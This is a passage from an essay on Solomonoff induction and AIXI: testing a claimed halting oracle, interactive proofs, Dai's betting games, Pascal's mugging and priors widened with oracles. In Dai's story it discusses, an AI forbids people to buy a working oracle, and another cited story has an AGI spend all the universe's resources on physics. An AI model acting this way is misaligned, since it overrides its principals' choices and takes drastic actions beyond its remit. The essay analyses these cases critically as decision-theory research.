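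In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) consider how to test such a box. They quote the logician Martin Davis, who asked in 1958 how anyone could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might one day bring us a device that computes a non-computable function. They propose asking the box questions for which people already have proofs. A single wrong answer would refute the claim. If the box got everything right, and took no longer on questions with complicated proofs than on easy ones, it would at least behave differently from a machine that searches for proofs. But Leitsch and colleagues don't count this as verification, because no finite test can establish a property of infinitely many answers. Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* connects this difficulty with the general problem of induction.

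Good tests can still rule out many counterfeits. Suppose the box is an ordinary computer that runs each program for $10^{100}$ steps and answers "never halts" if the program hasn't stopped by then. The testers can ask about a program that counts to $10^{101}$ and stops. The box will answer "never halts", and the testers will know this is wrong without running the program, because they can see from its code that it halts.

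A better counterfeit might search all proofs up to some enormous length and answer "never halts" if it found no proof that the given program halts. If the testers can guess which axioms it uses, they can write a program that runs the same search for a proof that the program itself halts, then loops forever if it finds one and halts if it doesn't. If the axioms are sound, the search finds no proof, because finding one would make the program loop forever and the proof would be wrong. The program therefore halts, but the counterfeit also finds no proof and answers "never halts".

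Each of these traps works because the testers can prove something that the counterfeit can't. But a large enough finite computer could settle every question that the testers can. If the box passed every test, they would know that it was at least as good at halting questions as everyone on Earth, but not whether it was a hypercomputer.

A false answer might also be impossible to expose. Suppose the box answers "halts" for a program that runs forever. The testers could ask whether the program halts within a million steps, then within a billion, and so on. The box could correctly answer "no" every time, just as it would if the program halted after some larger number of steps.

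The aliens' refusal to let anyone open the box therefore matters. Leitsch and colleagues point out that people rely on digital computers because they know how the machines work. If physicists could look inside the box and found a design that should work according to a well-tested theory, their confidence would no longer depend only on the box's record.

### Checking an answer without running the program

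A tester can sometimes check an answer it couldn't work out itself by asking the right follow-up questions. Suppose a box answers that two networks differ in more than their labels. The tester secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the box which one it was. If the networks do differ, a powerful enough box can always identify the right one. If they are the same, the box can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

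Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. The tester is the *verifier*, a computer with limited time, and the box is the *prover*, which may have unlimited computing power. Verifiers can check harder claims by questioning two provers that can't communicate, as detectives question suspects in separate rooms.

In *MIP\* = RE*, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) worked out what a verifier can confirm if the two provers also share quantum entanglement. Entanglement lets the provers coordinate their answers in ways that no advance plan could achieve, though it does not let them send messages. In one simple game, each prover receives a random bit and replies with a bit. Their replies must match for them to win, unless both received a 1, in which case the replies must differ. Entanglement can raise their win rate from at most 75% to about 85%.

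Ji and colleagues proved that two classes of problems, RE and MIP\*, are the same. RE contains the problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, including the halting problem. MIP\* contains the problems for which entangled provers can convince a verifier of every "yes" answer. The proof turns any program into a game in which each prover gets one question and gives one answer. If the program halts, provers with the right strategy and enough entanglement win every time. If it never halts, no quantum strategy wins more than half the time, so a verifier who sees 20 wins in 20 games can be almost sure that the program halts.

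The verifier's work depends on the program's length, not its running time. To achieve this, Ji and colleagues start with a series of games in which the verifier checks whether the program halts within n steps. They then compress the series so that game n covers $2^n$ steps while the verifier's work remains manageable. They apply the compression to its own results to obtain one game that covers any number of steps.

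With two such boxes, Earth's scientists could confirm that a program halts even if they could never run it to the end. But the theorem gives them less than this may suggest:

- It lets them confirm only "halts". *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes the provers as convincing a verifier "whether or not" a program halts, which is too generous. If the program never halts, the provers will keep losing, but they would also lose if they were faulty or weren't trying.
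- The scientists would have to be sure that the boxes couldn't communicate. The boxes would also need more entanglement for programs that run longer, so the most interesting cases would require impossibly large quantum systems.
- The boxes need not be oracles. If a program halts, a large enough ordinary computer can discover this by running it, and can find a winning strategy by searching through the possibilities.

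Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, proved a companion result that could help with the answer "never halts". Ji and colleagues use the standard model of entanglement, in which each prover measures its own part of a shared system. Lin uses a more general model, in which both provers measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. In some games under this model, the provers can always win if the program *never* halts, but win less than half the time if it halts.

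This would help the scientists only if nature allows the more general kind of entanglement. An experiment could in principle test this, because Ji and colleagues constructed a game that provers can always win under the general model but win less than half the time under the standard one. However, Lin notes that the game's question and answer sets have size about $10^{20}$, which makes the experiment impractical.

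Even if such experiments succeeded, the agent would still assign zero probability to a true oracle. A single program controlling both boxes could produce any finite run of wins, so programs on the agent's list could explain whatever the scientists saw.

### What it means to believe in an oracle

The ideal agent relies on the box's next answer but assigns zero probability to the box being an oracle. People debating Dai's example online have disagreed over whether such an agent believes in the oracle.

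One of them, Tim Tyler, thought a superintelligent agent would believe what its evidence showed, under every sensible definition of "believe" he could think of. He expected experience to outweigh any reasonable prior, so the agent would adapt to an oracle as it would to anything else. Tyler was right about the agent's forecasts of its observations, but the agent gives the hypothesis that the box is an oracle a prior probability of zero, which no amount of experience can raise.

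A participant who writes as cousin_it first argued the opposite, that the agent could never believe in the oracle, however many hard problems the box solved, whereas a person would soon be convinced. He later withdrew this argument because he concluded that the prior covers programs that generate observations rather than programs that define universes. If he was right, the prior contains no hypotheses about what is inside the box, so it doesn't rule out that the box is an oracle, and the AI in Dai's story was wrong to present its prior as a claim about what can exist.

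Dai still objected that people can give a better probability than the agent to the statement "this box is a halting oracle", although he granted that the statement isn't strictly a prediction of sensory experience. The agent could learn to predict that the scientists would announce their belief in the oracle, but it could do so without sharing that belief.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered a similar case, in which shops on every corner sell apparently infallible boxes. She would want an AI to use them, but would describe the AI as having computable hypotheses about how the boxes' answers relate to its other observations. Her reason was that nobody can ever know that a box is really a hypercomputer.

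She supported this with a theorem about tests. If a box is supposed to calculate a computable function, a tester can compare its answers with the right ones, one after another. The tester's confidence can then approach 100% if the box is always right and fall to zero if it ever makes a mistake. Kosoy pointed out that no computable procedure can do this for an uncomputable function.

The halting problem shows why. Suppose a program could read a box's answers and report a level of confidence that approached 100% for a true oracle and zero for every other box. For a true oracle, the confidence would stay above 50% from some point on. A second program could use this to find the correct answers to the first n questions. It would consider every list of n answers and every way of continuing each list. It would cross out a list once every continuation had led to a confidence of 50% or less at some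 stage after that point. Eventually only the correct list would remain, so the second program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Another participant objected that nobody can test an ordinary computer on every input either, and that if the cleverest scientists could find no fault with the box, it would be unreasonable to keep insisting that it has one. Kosoy replied that the cases differ in principle, because confidence in an ordinary computer can at least converge on the truth. Her theorem also applies to people if their reasoning is computable. Any method that would make them certain of a true oracle would also fail to reject some counterfeit. People who believe in the oracle are therefore relying on more than the box's answers, though this doesn't make their belief unreasonable.

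The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) went further in *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, a reply to Dai sent on the day of the original post. He argued that a finite mind has no evidence that could distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources", and should therefore give the two the same probability. This doesn't follow, because a computer that is merely too powerful for us to match would be uncomputable only in the second sense. The two probabilities can be equal only if we give such computers probability zero.

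Evidence can't change the *relative* odds of two hypotheses that predict the same observations. If someone initially considers a true oracle a thousand times less likely than a particular counterfeit that would pass all the same tests, they should still consider it a thousand times less likely after the tests. Dai's scientists can end up believing in the oracle because, unlike the ideal agent, they gave it some probability at the start, and their tests ruled out enough of the alternatives.

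Dai argued that if physics allows halting oracles, at some point it must be easier to build one than to build a counterfeit that passes every test. Each counterfeit the testers rule out should therefore make a real oracle more credible. This is a good argument if "easier" refers to engineering, since a finite computer that passed very demanding tests might not fit inside the box, or even inside the observable universe. But Solomonoff's prior depends only on a program's length, and a short program can describe a computer of any size. The agent will therefore always consider an enormous computer more likely than an oracle.

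## What can the agent lose when it has to act?

An agent that acts has to turn its forecasts into choices, and a tiny forecasting error can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the agent must bet one dollar, at even odds, on whether the next bit is 0 or 1. It gives 0 a probability of 50.001%, so it bets on 0. If the bit is 1, its log loss is 1.00003 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. After a million such errors, its total log loss would be only about 29 bits higher than if it had forecast 50% each time, but it would have lost a million dollars.

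The log-loss bound limits lost bets when the data are predictable. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, so if a 1,000-bit program prints the data, the agent guesses wrong at most about 1,000 times. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes this kind of limit for every computable sequence. But if even the best computable forecaster has a log loss of about one bit per step, the agent could guess wrong every time without exceeding the bound.

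An agent that can split its money is safer. Suppose it bets everything it owns on each bit, dividing the money between 0 and 1 in proportion to its forecasts, and each dollar on the right bit pays back two. After a string x of n bits, its fortune is $2^n\,\xi(x)$ times what it started with. By dominance, this is at least a fixed fraction of what any given rival would have by betting the same way. But many choices can't be split like this, such as which of two doors to go through.

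### A guessing game against a hypercomputer

In the 2009 discussion with Yudkowsky, Dai described a game in which the agent and a rival make all-or-nothing guesses about the next bit in each round. Their opponent uses a hypercomputer to calculate the agent's guess in advance, then picks the other bit. The rival always guesses 0.

The agent is wrong in every round, while the rival is right whenever the bit is 0, which happens infinitely often. If the agent guessed 0 in every round from some point on, the opponent would produce only 1s from then on, so the whole sequence would be computable. Because the agent learns every computable sequence, it would eventually guess 1, and the opponent would then produce a 0.

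The rival's lead also grows quickly. The agent loses at least one bit in every round, but by dominance it can't lose much more than Laplace's rule would. Laplace's rule would lose much less than one bit per round if either 0s or 1s were clearly more common, so 0s and 1s must be almost equally common. If the agent's loss can exceed that of Laplace's rule by at most 100 bits, then between 49% and 51% of the first million bits are 0s. After those million rounds, the rival leads by about half a million correct predictions, since the agent has made none.

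Yudkowsky replied that the proper test of a belief is its accumulated log score, where the log-loss bound still limits the agent's losses. He compared the game to a choice between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, where the environment always puts the tiger behind the door that the agent will choose. The agent's forecasts would get so close to 50% that its total log score would be only finitely worse than that of someone who always gave each door a 50% chance, but it would still meet the tiger every time. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought it required a "devilish" environment, run by an adversary cleverer than the agent. In other environments, he expected good forecasts to lead to good decisions.

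His reply explains the game well. An opponent can defeat any deterministic agent in the same way if it can calculate the agent's guesses. If the agent is an ordinary program, an ordinary computer can do this. Adding non-computable worlds to the agent's prior wouldn't help, because an opponent with a more powerful oracle could calculate the new agent's guesses. An agent that guessed by tossing a coin would be right about half the time, as long as the opponent couldn't foresee the toss. The deterministic agent therefore loses because its opponent can predict it, not because it assumes that the world is computable.

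### Bets that nobody can calculate

Dai accepted the point about log scores, but only for people who state their beliefs as numbers they can calculate. Suppose someone assigns probability 1/BB(100) to the next bit being 0, and a bet on 0 pays BB(101) if it wins. Nobody can calculate either BB(100) or BB(101) in practice, but BB(101) is provably larger, because adding one state to the longest-running 100-state machine can make it run for one more step. The expected payoff, BB(101)/BB(100), is therefore more than 1, and the person should accept the bet at a price of 1.

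Dai claimed that an agent can sometimes prove that one action has a higher expected utility than another even if it can't calculate either utility. He acknowledged that the agent would find no proof for some other pairs of actions, and said he had no theory of what to do then. Demski suggested calling such beliefs *incompletely specified*, because the agent can prove only some facts about them. He found it hard to see how an agent could act on them in general, since they don't give it a definite utility.

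A person can also refer to "BB(2¹⁰⁰)" in a few characters, but a program that prints this number would need at least about $2^{100}$ bits, because anyone who knew the number could use it to settle an enormous range of halting questions. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives almost no weight to a hypothesis that depends on the exact number, though a person might take the hypothesis seriously.

However, AIXI can't be offered Dai's bet as he stated it. Leike and Hutter assume that AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it can't receive a reward of BB(101). Yudkowsky asked for a concrete decision problem in which a computable strategy does decisively better than the agent, without a superior enemy working against the agent.

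### The busy beaver game

Dai answered with a game in which nobody reacts to what the agent does. A fixed sequence of bits contains BB(1) 1s, then a 0, then BB(2) 1s, then a 0, then BB(4) 1s, and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1:

| Bet | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Payoff if the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $1/2^{100}$ | $1/2^{100}$ |

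The first three runs of 1s have lengths 1, 6 and 107, so the first three 0s come in rounds 2, 9 and 117. The fourth 0 comes after another BB(8) 1s, more than any physical computer could count.

Someone who knows the rule should bet on 1 in all but the first few rounds. Betting on 0 throughout a run eventually wins 1 unit, while betting on 1 throughout wins the run's length divided by $2^{100}$, which is vastly more for later runs. It would be even better to bet on 0 only in the round where it appears, but no program can keep doing this, because each run is far longer than any number a short calculation from the previous runs could produce. Dai said that always betting on 1 beats every other computable strategy. This is slightly wrong, because a program could contain the positions of the first few 0s and gain a finite head start.

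Dai noticed that the agent makes two kinds of mistakes because it has no program that generates the whole sequence. After a long run of 1s, it becomes too confident that no more 0s will come. Early in a run, it overestimates the probability of a 0 in certain rounds. This second mistake costs it money, because it bets on 0 whenever it puts that probability above $2^{-100}$.

According to Dai, the agent bets on 0 in any round that a program of fewer than 100 bits can specify, given the earlier runs. For example, if the last completed run had L 1s, the agent will suspect that the next 0 comes in round 2L, or 2L + 1, or 3L² + 4. For later runs, the next 0 never comes in a round that such a short program can specify, so the agent loses all of these bets.

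Dai didn't add up the losses, but they total less than one unit per run. There are fewer than $2^{100}$ programs of fewer than 100 bits, so the agent makes fewer than $2^{100}$ bad bets per run, and each costs it the $1/2^{100}$ it would have won by betting on 1.

Dai's 100-bit condition is only approximate, but a more careful estimate gives a similar result. If it takes c bits to specify that the latest 0 was the last one, the agent gives the whole next run of 1s a probability of at least $2^{-c}$. The probabilities it gives to a 0 in each round of that run therefore add up to at most about 0.7c. These probabilities can exceed $2^{-100}$ in at most $0.7c \times 2^{100}$ rounds, which limits the loss to 0.7c units, or 14 units if c is 20. The value of c grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs. The player who always bets on 1 earns BB(8)/$2^{100}$ units from the fourth run alone,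 and the agent earns nearly as much.

The agent would lose even less in any game that people could play. Someone who had played one round every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have played about $4 \times 10^{26}$ rounds and would still be in the fourth run. They would have earned about 0.0003 units by always betting on 1, compared with 3 units by always betting on 0.

### Does the agent lose without limit?

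Dai's examples don't establish his claim that the agent does "infinitely worse" than a human in this game. A program can use the length L of the last completed run to predict a 1 in round 2L, whenever that round is still in the future. It makes infinitely many predictions, all correct. By the theorem that Lattimore and colleagues published two years after this exchange, the agent's probability for a 0 in those rounds must go to zero. It eventually falls below $2^{-100}$, and the agent then stops betting on 0 in those rounds.

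The same is true of any other fixed rule of this kind. The agent may need an enormous number of runs to unlearn one, because seeing an event with a probability of $2^{-100}$ fail to happen hardly changes anyone's beliefs. New rounds might also keep misleading the agent forever, so the theorem doesn't prove that the total loss is finite. But Dai needed to show that the bad bets never end, and the rounds he listed don't show that.

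The human player also starts with an advantage because she knows that the runs are busy beaver numbers. This would be very hard for anyone to work out from the data alone.

Dai expected someone to object that the agent's bad bets become too rare, so he described a version with shorter runs. The length of the next run, S(n+1), is the smallest whole number that no program of 100 bits or fewer can calculate from the earlier runs. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ such programs, so S(n+1) is below $2^{101}$. S is still non-computable, because no program can determine which numbers the short programs never print.

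In this version, betting on 1 doesn't always pay more than betting on 0. Betting on 1 throughout a run earns less than 2 units if the run has fewer than $2^{101}$ rounds, and less than the 1 unit earned by betting on 0 if it has fewer than $2^{100}$. Raising the limit from 100 bits to 200 would fix this. Every number below $2^{150}$ has a program of 150 bits plus a small overhead, so each run would have at least $2^{150}$ rounds and betting on 1 would earn at least $2^{50}$ units. The agent's loss per run would still be only a few units.

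This version also brings back something like an enemy, even though nobody watches the agent, because the rule places each 0 in the first round that short programs can't pick out, which is where the agent least expects it. The busy beaver sequence is a better answer to Yudkowsky because its definition doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

### Turning down a real hypercomputer

In Dai's story about the aliens, the AI makes a more practical mistake by forbidding people to buy a working halting oracle. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the general question of whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff's method would do as well as any other agent people could build, even though its beliefs would seem wrong to us.

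Yudkowsky had considered a similar device in *Complexity and Intelligence*, the post under which Dai first proposed a busy beaver game. He imagined a bright light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether programs halt. He argued that someone who couldn't already tell whether programs halt couldn't learn that the light's answers were true by looking at it, and would need to have been "constructed with faith in the light". He reasoned that a mind with unlimited memory could close its eyes, write out every experience it might have and work out its reaction to each, so having one of those experiences couldn't give it justified mathematical knowledge that it didn't already have.

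This overlooks the information an agent gets from seeing which experience occurs. A mind with its eyes closed can imagine both the light flashing and the light staying off, but it can't tell which will happen. If the light has been right in every test so far, seeing it flash is good evidence that the next program halts. This requires only ordinary confidence that a pattern will continue, and Solomonoff's prior provides enough of it to make the agent nearly certain of the next answer, as the discussion of the aliens' box showed.

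Once the agent has tested the box, it should be willing to give up some reward for more answers. It remains sure that the box will eventually fail, but this hardly affects how much it should give up if it cares less about later rewards. Leike and Hutter use the lemma that if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values can differ by at most the share of the total weight on rewards after step k. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, everything after step 1,000 has only about 0.004% of the weight.

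The agent can lose much more by never testing the box. Dai's aliens offered a free sample, but a physicist who proposed building a black hole computer would be asking for a huge investment. If she trusted the theory behind it, she would expect correct answers from the first question. No program on the agent's list can describe the device as she does, so each has to produce the answers in some other way, perhaps by running the program it is asked about for a limited time and then answering "never halts". The agent may therefore expect little from the device on hard questions and decline to build it.

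The bound on log loss doesn't protect the agent here, because it covers only the observations the agent makes. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not those of the actions it doesn't take. They also show that a bad prior can keep it from ever finding out. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a chosen computable policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects future rewards that aren't too close to zero, so it never discovers that the hypothesis is false.

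This can happen even in computable worlds. Leike and Hutter note that making the agent explore more can reduce the problem. An agent that tried unfamiliar devices out of curiosity would be more likely to discover a useful hypercomputer, even if it never believed it had found one.

### Guarantees outside the agent's class of worlds

The theorems that show AIXI is optimal apply only to worlds that its prior covers, so they don't show how it would do in a world with a halting oracle. One theorem shows that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Another shows that AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

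Losing these guarantees is less serious than it sounds, because Leike and Hutter found that they were already weak. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies ever choose differently, some computable environment rewards only the first policy's choice, so the second can't do at least as well in every environment. The intelligence measure depends on the choice of universal machine, and AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different machine from the one that defines AIXI's prior.

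In a non-computable world, the agent would lose the assurance that its forecasts about the distant future become accurate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that M *merges strongly* with every computable measure: as the data accumulate, its probabilities for all future events, however distant, approach the true ones. M does not merge strongly with some coins that have a fixed, non-computable bias. It can predict each toss of such a coin well and still get some long-run probabilities wrong, and an agent needs accurate long-run probabilities to plan for the distant future.

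### Goals that involve non-computable things

AIXI's goal is to receive rewards, which it can count in any kind of world. Other agents might have goals about the world itself, such as curing a disease or keeping people alive. Such an agent has to estimate how well its goal is met under each hypothesis, and its hypotheses may leave out what the goal is about.

Suppose an agent's designers ask it to create a true halting oracle. If the agent's computable hypotheses are possible worlds, none of them contains such an oracle. Every plan therefore has an expected value of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. It might build a working oracle by accident, but it might just as well do nothing. Good predictions wouldn't help, because the problem lies in how the agent values what it predicts.

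A more realistic case involves people who want there to be as many good lives as possible. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai suggests that they might want to trade influence in our universe for influence in universes with far greater resources, perhaps including the ability to do infinite computation. Solomonoff's prior covers a world in which an ordinary computer runs forever, but not one in which a hypercomputer completes infinitely many steps and someone then uses the result. An agent with this prior would therefore see no value in the part of the trade that depended on a hypercomputer.

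### Staking everything on a hypercomputer

A designer might respond by giving hypercomputers a small positive probability. But if the agent's utility function has no upper limit, even a tiny probability could determine everything it does. In the short story *An AGI's Repugnant Physics Experiment*, an agent with roughly utilitarian values notices edge cases in physics that offer a slim chance of expanding far beyond the known universe. The possible payoff is so large that the agent spends all the resources in the universe on improving its model of fundamental physics.

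Suppose the known universe could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and a hypercomputer could support $10^{10^{100}}$. If the chance of building one is only 1 in $10^{100}$, the expected number of centuries is still $10^{10^{100}-100}$. An agent that maximizes expected centuries of life would give up everything else for that chance.

Yudkowsky had introduced this kind of problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. His later post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains why a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the stranger instead promises to save $10^{100}$ people. One might reply that the story takes more than 332 bits to specify, which makes its probability less than about $10^{-100}$. But $10^{10^{100}}$ takes only a few more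 bits to specify than $10^{100}$, so the promised benefit grows far faster than the probability shrinks.

The problem doesn't depend on hypercomputers. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, with a prior of this type, a computable utility function has finite expected values only if it is bounded. The idea is as follows:

1. Among the programs of n bits that halt, take the one that prints the largest number, N. Like the busy beaver function, N outgrows every computable function of n.
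2. Add a fixed set of instructions that search for a possible series of observations with a utility of at least N (or at most −N) and then produce it. The search succeeds because the utility function is computable and unbounded.
3. The resulting hypothesis has a weight of about $2^{-n}$, up to a constant factor. Its contribution to expected utility is therefore at least about $2^{-n}N$ in size, which grows without limit as n increases, so the sum never settles on a value.

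*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends this to agents that choose between policies. If an agent's utility function depends only on its observations and is computable and unbounded, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies. De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem, including a smaller set of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function, but thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

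Excluding hypercomputers from the prior therefore does little to protect the agent from extreme stakes. The prior still allows enormous finite computers, and the agent could bet everything on the chance that a large enough one exists.

### Would a penalty for large stakes help?

*Pascal's Muggle* also discusses an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. In a world of X people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the probability that you are one of those few should be roughly 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. It cancels the size of the promised benefit and, together with the usual penalty for complexity, should give the agent finite expected utilities.

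He also gives an example of how the penalty could go wrong. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data, but they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run $10^{10^{100}}$ lives. Much like the AI that rejects Dai's aliens, her colleague rejects the equations because no possible amount of evidence could overcome a prior probability that low.

With a hypercomputer that could run infinitely many lives, the penalty would reduce the probability to zero, which is where the agent started. Yudkowsky doesn't resolve the infinite case and suggests that infinity itself may be the problem.

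A commenter on the post objected to the penalty with an example in which someone builds hypercomputers by complicated artificial means and uses them to simulate arbitrarily many happy lives. All the simulated people see a sign floating in front of them that says they are in a simulation. The commenter thought this scenario very improbable, but not *astronomically* so, and considered it unreasonable to give it almost no chance and then take it seriously as soon as some evidence appeared. Someone replied that such a huge change of belief is justified, because if nearly everyone in that world sees the sign, not seeing it is extremely strong evidence that you are among the few outside the simulation.

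Both were partly right. The reply explains how someone who already accepted that such a world existed could learn that they were in a rare position of influence. But it doesn't explain why the physicist's colleague should doubt well-supported equations because of how valuable their consequences would be. The probability of a physical theory should depend on the evidence and how simple the theory is.

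The commenter preferred a bounded utility function that gives some weight to achieving very large payoffs. Without evidence that hypercomputers are possible, the agent would make no great sacrifices to pursue them. If strong evidence appeared, and its other goals were mostly satisfied, it could give hypercomputers more attention. This seems better than the penalty because it changes what the agent wants rather than what it believes. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the opposite approach of being extremely confident that anyone who promises such payoffs is lying or mistaken. It concedes that an agent with this attitude might still take some long-shot gambles.

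Bounded utility has drawbacks too. Another commenter asked whether someone who learned that the universe contained far more people than they had thought should stop caring about the extra lives. The designers also have to set the bound in the right place. Suppose the best possible outcome has a utility of 1 and a good future for the known universe has a utility of 0.5. A one in $10^{40}$ chance of a hypercomputer can then add at most $10^{-40}$, so the agent will ignore it. But if the designers leave so much room for hypercomputers that a good future for the known universe has a utility of only $10^{-50}$, the same chance could outweigh that future.

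## Can the prior be widened to cover non-computable worlds?

The most direct way to make an agent consider hypercomputers possible is to add them to its hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior leaves out halting oracles because no ordinary program describes one, so a designer could write the hypotheses in a more expressive language.

### Programs that consult an oracle

Suppose that each program behind the prior can, at any step, name another program and receive the correct answer to whether it halts. The designer again gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length. Call the resulting prior M₁. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a convenient setup for such priors, a universal machine with one input tape for the program and another for the oracle. (The oracle tape there holds something more ordinary, such as a snapshot of all available data.)

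A short oracle program can print the digits of Ω. An ordinary program can keep adding up the weights of halting programs and stop once the total passes 1/2. If the oracle says that this program halts, Ω is above 1/2 and its first binary digit is 1. A similar test with 1/4 or 3/4 gives the second digit, and so on. If the oracle program has 300 bits, an agent using M₁ loses at most 300 bits on the orb's digits, however many the orb emits, while an agent using M loses about one bit per digit.

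For the aliens' box, the forecasts improve much less, since M loses only about 160 bits on the first billion answers. The main change is that the agent now starts with a positive weight on the hypothesis that the box will be right forever, and evidence can raise that weight.

Dai objected to this repair in the same 2005 post as the story about the aliens, saying that it only moves the problem up a level. The proof that no program solves the halting problem also shows that no oracle program can always determine whether oracle programs halt. So if the aliens came back with a box that answers halting questions about oracle programs, M₁ would give probability zero to the hypothesis that this box is always right.

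### The arithmetical hierarchy

Mathematicians use the *arithmetical hierarchy* to measure how far a question lies beyond the reach of programs. They count the alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases that have to come before something a program can check:

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a k such that… | Program P halts (there is a step k at which it stops) |
| Π₁ | For every k… | P never halts |
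| Σ₂ | There is a j such that for every k… | P runs forever on at least one input |
| Π₂ | For every j there is a k such that… | P halts on every input |

The levels continue without end. A question that fits both the Σₙ and Πₙ forms is Δₙ. The Δ₁ questions are the computable ones, and the Δ₂ questions are the limit-computable ones.

Each step up corresponds to a stronger oracle. Someone with a halting oracle can search for an input on which P runs forever by asking whether P halts on each input in turn. The search will find such an input if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. With a halting oracle, a Σ₂ question is therefore like an ordinary halting question, in that a search can confirm "yes" but not "no". A theorem by the logician Emil Post extends this to every level.

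*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* places several versions of Solomonoff's prior in the arithmetical hierarchy. Whether M(x) exceeds a given fraction is a Σ₁ question, because a program can add up weights until the total passes that fraction. The corresponding questions about M's next-bit predictions and the rescaled prior are Δ₂.

One version leaves out every program that eventually stops producing output. It gives no probability to the data ending, but it is harder to compute. Counting a program requires knowing whether, for every length n, the program has printed n bits by some time, which is a Π₂ question. For some universal machines, this prior is not even limit-computable.

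AIXI can be harder to calculate than its prior, because it also has to choose the best action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give two reasons. Suppose two actions are equally good. A program's estimates of their values might be 0.701 and 0.699, then 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on, so that its choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin ε of the best avoids this. The other difficulty is that Hutter's original formula for an infinite future considers only cases in which the environment never stops sending percepts. Leike and Hutter avoid it by calculating values one step at a time:

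| Version of AIXI, with an infinite future | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's original formula | At most Δ₄ | At most Δ₃ |
| Step-by-step formula | At most Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

Only the version in the bottom right-hand corner is certain to be limit-computable. This matters to Leike and Hutter because ordinary programs can approach only limit-computable functions. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet this standard, because otherwise it can't guide practical research.

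### What one more level costs

M₁ doesn't meet that standard. With a halting oracle, a program can compute any limit-computable probability, so M₁ dominates all limit-computable measures. But no limit-computable prior dominates them all, by Hutter's theorem from the discussion of Reichenbach. M₁ is therefore not limit-computable, and any program meant to approximate it will fail to converge to the right value for some strings.

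*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) compares seven classes of hypotheses. The largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate is the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, which Solomonoff's prior M already dominates. If the prior were widened to dominate any larger class in the comparison, no program could compute it, even in the limit.

A program with a second oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first, could compute M₁'s predictions. By Putnam's argument, such a program could then print a sequence that M₁ never learns. A prior M₂ over programs that can use the second oracle would learn that sequence, but a program with a third oracle could print one that M₂ never learns. Kusum (2026) states more generally, in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, that for any deterministic oracle, the best predictor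 for programs that can use it makes predictions that are limit-computable with that oracle but not computable with it.

Even without exotic physics, a world falls outside the prior if it contains another AIXI agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Solomonoff's mixture belongs to its own class of hypotheses, but the AIXI agent doesn't. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply in such a world. Widening the prior to include AIXI would define a more powerful agent, and a world containing two of those agents would be outside the new prior.

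### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

A *reflective oracle* avoids this mismatch. It answers questions about whether a randomized machine, which may use the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No deterministic oracle could answer correctly, but a reflective oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and a reflective oracle is allowed to randomize when the probability is exactly 1/2.

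Kusum explains that the hypotheses computable with such an oracle include one that dominates all the others and whose predictions are also computable with the oracle. Reichenbach's argument required both properties, but none of the ordinary classes had both.

However, a reflective oracle doesn't have to solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine outputs 1 if program P halts and otherwise runs forever without output. If P never halts, the definition allows the oracle to treat the missing output as a 1, a 0 or any mixture of the two. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable. By Hutter's theorem, the best predictor for such an oracle must leave out some worlds that M₁ covers. Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include agents like itself, but they don't guarantee that those hypotheses include the aliens' box.

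### Machines that revise their output

One can also widen the prior without oracles. The machines behind Solomonoff's prior can't change a bit once they have printed it. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber considers *general Turing machines*, which can edit their earlier output. A program for such a machine describes a sequence if it changes each bit at most finitely many times.

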